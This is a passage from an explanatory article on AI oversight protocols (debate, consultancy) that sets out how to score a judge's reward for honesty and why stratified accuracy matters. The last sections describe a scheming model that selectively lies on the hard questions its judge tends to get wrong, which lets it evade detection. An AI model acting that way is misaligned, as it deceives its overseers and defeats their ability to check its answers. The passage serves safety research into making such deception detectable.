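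The protocol requires arguments to be *stable*, meaning that small errors in the subclaims' probabilities can't change the conclusion much. (A July 2026 revision corrected the definition of stability after an error in the main theorem.) It rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct. If true answers to hard questions tend to need unstable arguments, the protocol would reject many of them along with the lies. Average accuracy would hide this, so tests of the protocol should report how often it accepts true and false answers in each stratum.

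### Scoring the reward for honesty

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues think judge accuracy is the wrong measure. Their example, which they call OpenTrust, is a judge who always accepts the expert model's answer. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the expert, that judge would score more than 90% on a sample of school mathematics problems.

The *agent score difference* measures how much a model gains by telling the truth. Experimenters run the protocol twice on each question, once with the model arguing for the true answer and once for the false one. If the judge gives the model's answer probability t in the first run and f in the second, the score is log t − log f. With t = 0.8 and f = 0.6, it is about 0.29. The OpenTrust protocol scores zero because the judge believes the truth and the lie equally.

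The reported results use a version of the score that can't become infinite, which simplifies to 2(t − f). On 100 questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, the judge alone 1.24, and consultancy between 0.28 and 0.37. This score contains the same information as the average probability the judge gives to the truth when experimenters assign the sides evenly. If the judge's verdicts are all or nothing, t − f is twice the accuracy, minus one.

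They report only averages, but the score is easy to break down by difficulty. Here is the breakdown for the worked example, treated as a debate with assigned sides.

| Stratum | Accuracy with protocol | t − f |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 97% | 0.94 |
| Medium | 80% | 0.60 |
| Hard | 50% | 0 |
| All | 82.5% | 0.65 |

When the judge's accuracy on hard questions is 50%, the model gets as much reward for lying on them as for telling the truth, even if average accuracy is high enough to suggest a strong reward for honesty. Below 50%, it would get more for lying. Honest habits from the other questions might carry over to the hard ones, but if the model can tell which questions are hard, its rewards give it no incentive to be honest on them.

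Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that future work should look at the worst scores rather than the average. Experimenters could find the 5% of questions with the worst scores in one set of runs, then measure the score on those questions in another set. The score on the single worst question isn't a useful measure because, with one all-or-nothing verdict per run, at least one question will usually score as badly as possible by chance.

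### Ordinary mistakes and worst cases

Stratified results are good evidence about a model that isn't scheming, because its mistakes come from missing knowledge or bad reasoning and are not chosen to suit the judge's weaknesses. A developer who knows roughly how many hard questions the model will face can weight the strata accordingly and predict how many errors will get past the judge. The breakdown also shows where the judge needs more help.

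Reporting accuracy by stratum can't rule out selective deception by a scheming model, because each stratum's accuracy is still an average and can hide rare errors. If a judge makes no mistakes on 200 hard questions, its true error rate could still be as high as 1.5%, at the 95% confidence level. Over a million similar questions, the judge could then be wrong on 15,000, and a model that could recognize those questions would need to exploit only a few. More data would lower the upper limit on the error rate, but no realistic sample would bring it to zero.

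A worst-case guarantee has to come from the structure of the task. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* bounds the chance of accepting each false claim, whatever the model does, with no averaging over questions. In its example, an organizer checks a conference schedule for conflicts by testing requirements picked at random. If the schedule breaks only one of 20 requirements, each random check has a 5% chance of finding it. An organizer who never repeats a check has to test 19 of the 20 to have a 95% chance of finding it. Some tasks have much more efficient checks, but many important questions have no known check of this kind.

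Low accuracy on hard questions is more informative about selective deception than high accuracy. A judge with 50% accuracy has a weakness that lets through both honest mistakes and deliberate lies. A judge with 95% accuracy will catch most honest mistakes on similar questions, but a deceptive model may still be able to identify the questions this judge gets wrong and lie only on those.
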